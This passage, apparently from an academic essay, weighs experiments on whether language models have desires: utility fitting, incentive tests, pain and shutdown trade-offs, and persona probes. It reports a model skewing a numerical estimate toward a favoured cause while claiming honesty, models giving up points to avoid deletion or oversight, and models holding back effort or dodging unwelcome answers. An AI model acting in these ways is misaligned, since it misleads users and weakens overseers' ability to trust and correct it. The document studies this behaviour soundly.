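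The first part of this reply would also count against wanting in animals. People take the rats that ate eagerly under electrical stimulation to have revealed part of the mechanism of wanting. If animals want things, some mechanism in them produces the wanting, so finding a mechanism in a model can't by itself count against wanting. The sceptic has to name something that the rat's mechanism has and the model's lacks. The actor comparison does this better, because it implies that the model represents a character's wants and has none of its own.

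An experiment could test that claim. Suppose a user asks a language agent to translate the sentence "Get the package to door 12" into French. The agent represents the goal but does nothing to achieve it. In another session, a user gives the agent the same sentence as an instruction, and it books a courier. Researchers could look for a state that is present in the second session and absent in the first. Such a state might only mark the kind of prompt, so they would have to test what it does. They would add it to the translating agent and see whether the agent stopped translating and started looking for a courier. They would also remove it from the other agent and see whether that agent stopped trying to deliver the package but could still say what the goal was, describe a good plan for it and answer questions about door 12.

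If both edits worked, the researchers would have separated representing a goal from having it within one system. They would then need to check that the agent's beliefs about the building had not changed, that the agent found new means when the courier was unavailable, and that the state did the same job for goals other than deliveries. They would also need to show that the state kept working when the agent changed character, to answer the comparison with an actor. None of the experiments on grids, mazes or emotions has done this. The emotion study is the most promising starting point because its vectors affect choices, but they respond to a character's desperation in a story as well as to the assistant's.

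A representationalist should accept that such a result shows the agent wants the package delivered, and a motivational theorist would probably agree. A hedonic theorist would still ask whether the prospect of delivery pleases the agent, which steering can't show.

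## Evidence from choices and effort

Researchers can also look for wants in a model's behavior, by giving it options and recording what it picks. Picking an option takes no effort or sacrifice, so a stronger test is whether the model will work harder for what it picked or give something up to get it.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would pick one outcome over the other.

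They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would reproduce these probabilities. In the statistical model they used, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of picking x over y is

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d),\qquad\text{where } d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The function Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%. Suppose three outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model should pick x over y about 84% of the time, y over z about 84% of the time, and x over z about 98% of the time. If it picked z over x half the time, no set of means would fit all three results, and its preferences would be incoherent.

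A utility function fit the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of triples, whereas random answers would produce such cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also answered more decisively, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Probably no developer wanted some of the rankings. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

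Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results rule out random answers, but a coherent ranking need not reflect what the ranker wants. A careers adviser can consistently rank fifty jobs for a client without wanting any of them. The museum question doesn't remove this doubt, because a model that names a painting is still only answering a question.

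*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, tested models on games in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Most models split it equally, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. Hiding the game's social setting or steering the models' activations moved them toward keeping more, while assigning them a persona had less effect. The paper also used a job-search task, in which a worker accepts or rejects wage offers one after another. Someone who turns down a decent offer to wait for a better one must value later pay fairly highly, so the refusals show how much a searcher discounts the future. The models' decisions in this task fitted consistent preferences less well, and the preferences were more fragile. A model could learn from text that an equal split is the familiar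 answer, but the job search requires it to apply the same preference over several steps, as acting on a desire would.

Even well-designed questions may not predict what a model does in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions like those economists ask people, and to the same models' play in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in their answers than in their play. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models fall short of maximising expected utility, and notes that such methods describe behaviour but not the mechanism behind it.

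### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether rankings of this kind motivate models to do anything. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the paired choices with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

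Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the pieces in each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and a majority vote decided which piece won.

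If the preferences worked as incentives, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The researchers used the same method to test three other changes to the prompt:

| First piece compared with second | How often the first won | 95% interval |
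|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Model urged to do its best, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging reliably improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made them longer, with rarer words and, in essays, deeper arguments. Some models refused when the prompt offered harmful outcomes, such as research on bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. The researchers excluded these refusals and found that the remaining work was worse than when the prompt offered no outcome. Replacing a less preferred outcome with a preferred one had no reliable effect on any measured feature of the text.

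This result distinguishes representing a ranking from being motivated by it. A desire is supposed to combine with beliefs to make an agent act to satisfy it. The models read in the prompt that better work could bring about an outcome they had ranked highly, and they were able to do better work, but the ranking made no detectable difference to what they wrote.

### How much the null result shows

Zhou and Ackerman respond to the worry that the models were already doing their best. They reply that urging improved the same kinds of work, and that pieces written for preferred outcomes were no better than ordinary pieces, which were worse than the urged ones. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. This is a good answer for these four tasks. But the researchers chose them after finding that urging didn't raise scores on standard science, mathematics and coding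 tests, so the large effect of urging is partly a result of that choice.

The models may also not have believed the offer, since it would be reasonable to doubt that a sponsor will save a thousand lives because of an essay. The researchers answer that the models' work did change when the same kind of prompt included harmful outcomes, and that their written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The first point is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained to avoid anything resembling a bioweapon may hold back without believing in the sponsor, just as someone may refuse to stick pins in a photograph of her mother without believing that it would hurt her mother. The second is better evidence, although models can leave things out of their written reasoning.

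The study may have contrasted the wrong outcomes. In three of the four groups, even the less preferred outcome was good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand, so the models had nothing to oppose. Only the policies included outcomes a model might want to prevent, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, which several models ranked last. In the 10% of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the policies, where models seem to have done worse work for those they ranked low. This evidence is weak because there was no reliable trend across all the comparisons. Together with the results for harmful outcomes, though, it suggests that models may hold back for outcomes they reject without trying harder for those they favour. A disposition to hold back is also a disposition to act, so a motivational theorist could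 count it as a weak desire that the outcome not happen.

People don't always work harder for outcomes they want. A court interpreter may sincerely hope that the defendant goes free and still translate the prosecutor's questions as carefully as the defence lawyer's, because she holds all her work to the same standard. Models may have a similar standard, because developers train them to write well whatever the topic. Someone who sincerely prefers that strangers in another country survive may also write the same essay whether or not a donation depends on it.

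Zhou and Ackerman had no human participants, citing the project's scope and budget. A useful comparison would give volunteers the same paired choices, enter them in the same competition with real donations, and have the same panel judge their writing. If their essays for favourite causes also won 51% of the time, the test could not detect desires that people certainly have. If they won 65% of the time, the models' result would be much stronger evidence that the models lack something. Another group of volunteers, told that the sponsor was imaginary, would show how much disbelief alone reduces effort.

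The researchers think their point holds without this comparison, and that we should assume by default that these models have no desires. The first claim is right if it means that a coherent ranking isn't by itself evidence of a motive. The second goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment tested one way of rewarding a model, with outcomes far removed from the task, and the judges declared more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie, so it could have missed small effects.

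### When the outcome depends directly on the work

Other experiments have found that what a model favours does affect its work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet depended on the answer, with an estimate on one side of a threshold sending a donation to a good cause and one on the other side sending it to a bad cause. Most models' estimates shifted toward the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a figure below 40 million to help the good cause. It first calculated 54 million, then lowered its estimate of spots per giraffe several times until the total reached 36 million, while writing that it was giving an honest answer.

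This behavior is much closer to how a desire works than anything in the essay study, because the model found a means to the outcome and kept adjusting until it worked. The difference may be that the task made clear exactly which answer would help the good cause, whereas nobody knows which sentence will win an essay competition. But the model may also have inferred that the user wanted the good cause to get the money. A Qwen model's reasoning included this inference. An experimenter could test this by having the user openly hope for the bad cause and checking whether the estimates moved the other way.

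In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues told three models to send bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted each model's attempts before it gave up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient (0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Persistence after failure is a good sign of a goal, but the recipient was part of the task here, and a model may stop sooner when a payment seems improper. GPT-5.5, for example, usually refused to pay American political parties. The researchers excluded refusals, but milder reluctance could still have reduced the number of attempts. Reluctance doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient, more than when the user named one they tended to choose.

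In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they picked. For example, a model could choose between converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius, or between writing 40 or 80 crossword clues. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the asker. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, preference cycles were rarer in more capable models.

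Developers have no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work, so they probably didn't instil this preference deliberately. It is also a disposition that affects what the models do, which is all Wang and colleagues mean by a preference. A motivational theorist could accept it as a weak desire. Wang and colleagues' least convincing result concerns what they call leisure. They let models write freely, made up questions that would elicit similar writing, and found that the models nearly always chose these questions over ones people had asked. That may show only that models favour the text they are most likely to produce anyway.

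A similar doubt applies to models' reports of their own motivation. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these reports with the models' choices, effort and performance, but a model that reports being keen on a task may simply be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

### Giving something up

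A choice is more informative when it means giving something up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models play a game for points. In some versions, the highest-scoring move came with a stated amount of pain; in others, a lower-scoring move came with a stated amount of pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each played at least one version by mostly going for points until the pain or pleasure passed a certain level, then mostly switching. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was. A switch at a certain level suggests that a model is weighing points against pain or pleasure, while avoiding pain at every level could be a reaction to the word "pain".

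In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with things that could happen to a model. In five versions, picking 3 earned three points but brought some degree of shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities or reduced computing power. In the sixth, picking 2 earned free time. The researchers tested eight models on every version, at eleven levels of severity. The level had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations. The researchers considered the change orderly enough to call coherent in only 5, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave up points to avoid deletion once the chance of it reached about 50%, but never gave up a point for free time.

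A model might avoid deletion only because a deleted model can't earn more points. To test this, the researchers told the models in some runs that this was the final round. The results didn't fit that explanation, but they didn't form a clear alternative pattern either.

These trade-offs also show how strongly a model avoids a given threat, measured by the points it gives up. Giving up points means departing from its instructions, which were to maximise them. But the points were worthless outside the game and nobody was going to delete anything, so a model could have been working out what a character who feared deletion would do. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used a more active setting, in which an agent read letters and its taste in content could conflict with earning coins. A sceptic could say that the agent was only choosing between actions that earned more or fewer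 coins. According to the study, pure coin-seeking would have looked the same in every model and condition, but the behaviour varied. That rules out an agent that cares only about coins and is good at collecting them, but the variation could also come from some models being more easily distracted than others.

A better experiment would make the agent choose between a task it prefers and a goal it has been working towards. Suppose a coding agent has spent hours on a program, and it can switch to a task it consistently picks over others only if it hands the unfinished program to another agent. If it gives up the program for that task but not for one it ranks lower, whether or not the user seems to approve, its preference has outweighed a goal that was already guiding its behaviour.

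### How stable the preferences are

Small changes in wording often make little difference to models' choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts, including one about whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and found no reliable shift in the choices of four models. Changing the emphasis has more effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same odds as a chance of gain or a chance of loss, and the models' advice differed in 34% of comparisons, versus 7% when the same wording was run again.

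A model's choices also depend on the surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models paired choices, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about two and a half times as high in one setting as in another. The bare question was one of the more unusual settings rather than a neutral baseline. GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life came from bare questions, so it may not hold when the model is writing a news article.

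Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. This complicates the finding that preferences become more coherent with scale, because a model can rank outcomes without cycles in every setting and still rank them differently in each.

This instability has different implications under different theories of desire. An interpretationist can include the setting in the description of the goal if the choices change predictably with it, but has no goal to ascribe if they change erratically. For a motivational theorist, a disposition that appears only when the model is writing news is at best a desire it has while writing news. A representationalist needs to know whether the setting changes the goal or only the model's beliefs about what the user expects, which can't be determined from choices alone. On a reward theory, wording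 can change a choice without changing the link between an outcome and learning, and on a hedonic theory it can change which option seems pleasant, so unstable choices are only weak evidence against desire on either theory. They are the strongest evidence against caring, which is supposed to last. A father would not care much about his daughter if his concern for her depended on whether he was writing a letter or a newspaper column.

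Assigning a model a character can change its preferences completely, as one would expect if it is playing a role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of each of two models to predict which tasks the ordinary assistant would choose. The probe also predicted, to some extent, the choices of other characters, including an evil one that tended to like what the assistant disliked. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, adding the pattern the probe had found to the activations also changed what the characters chose.

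So at least part of the mechanism is shared by characters that want opposite things. It seems to mark an option as attractive to whichever character the model is playing, and that mark then affects the choice. This is partial evidence of a state that keeps the same function when the character changes, which the earlier experiments on grids, mazes and emotions failed to isolate. A representationalist could compare it to a desire box whose contents each character replaces. But if the contents change completely with the character, finding the box doesn't show that the model wants anything of its own, apart from what its characters want.
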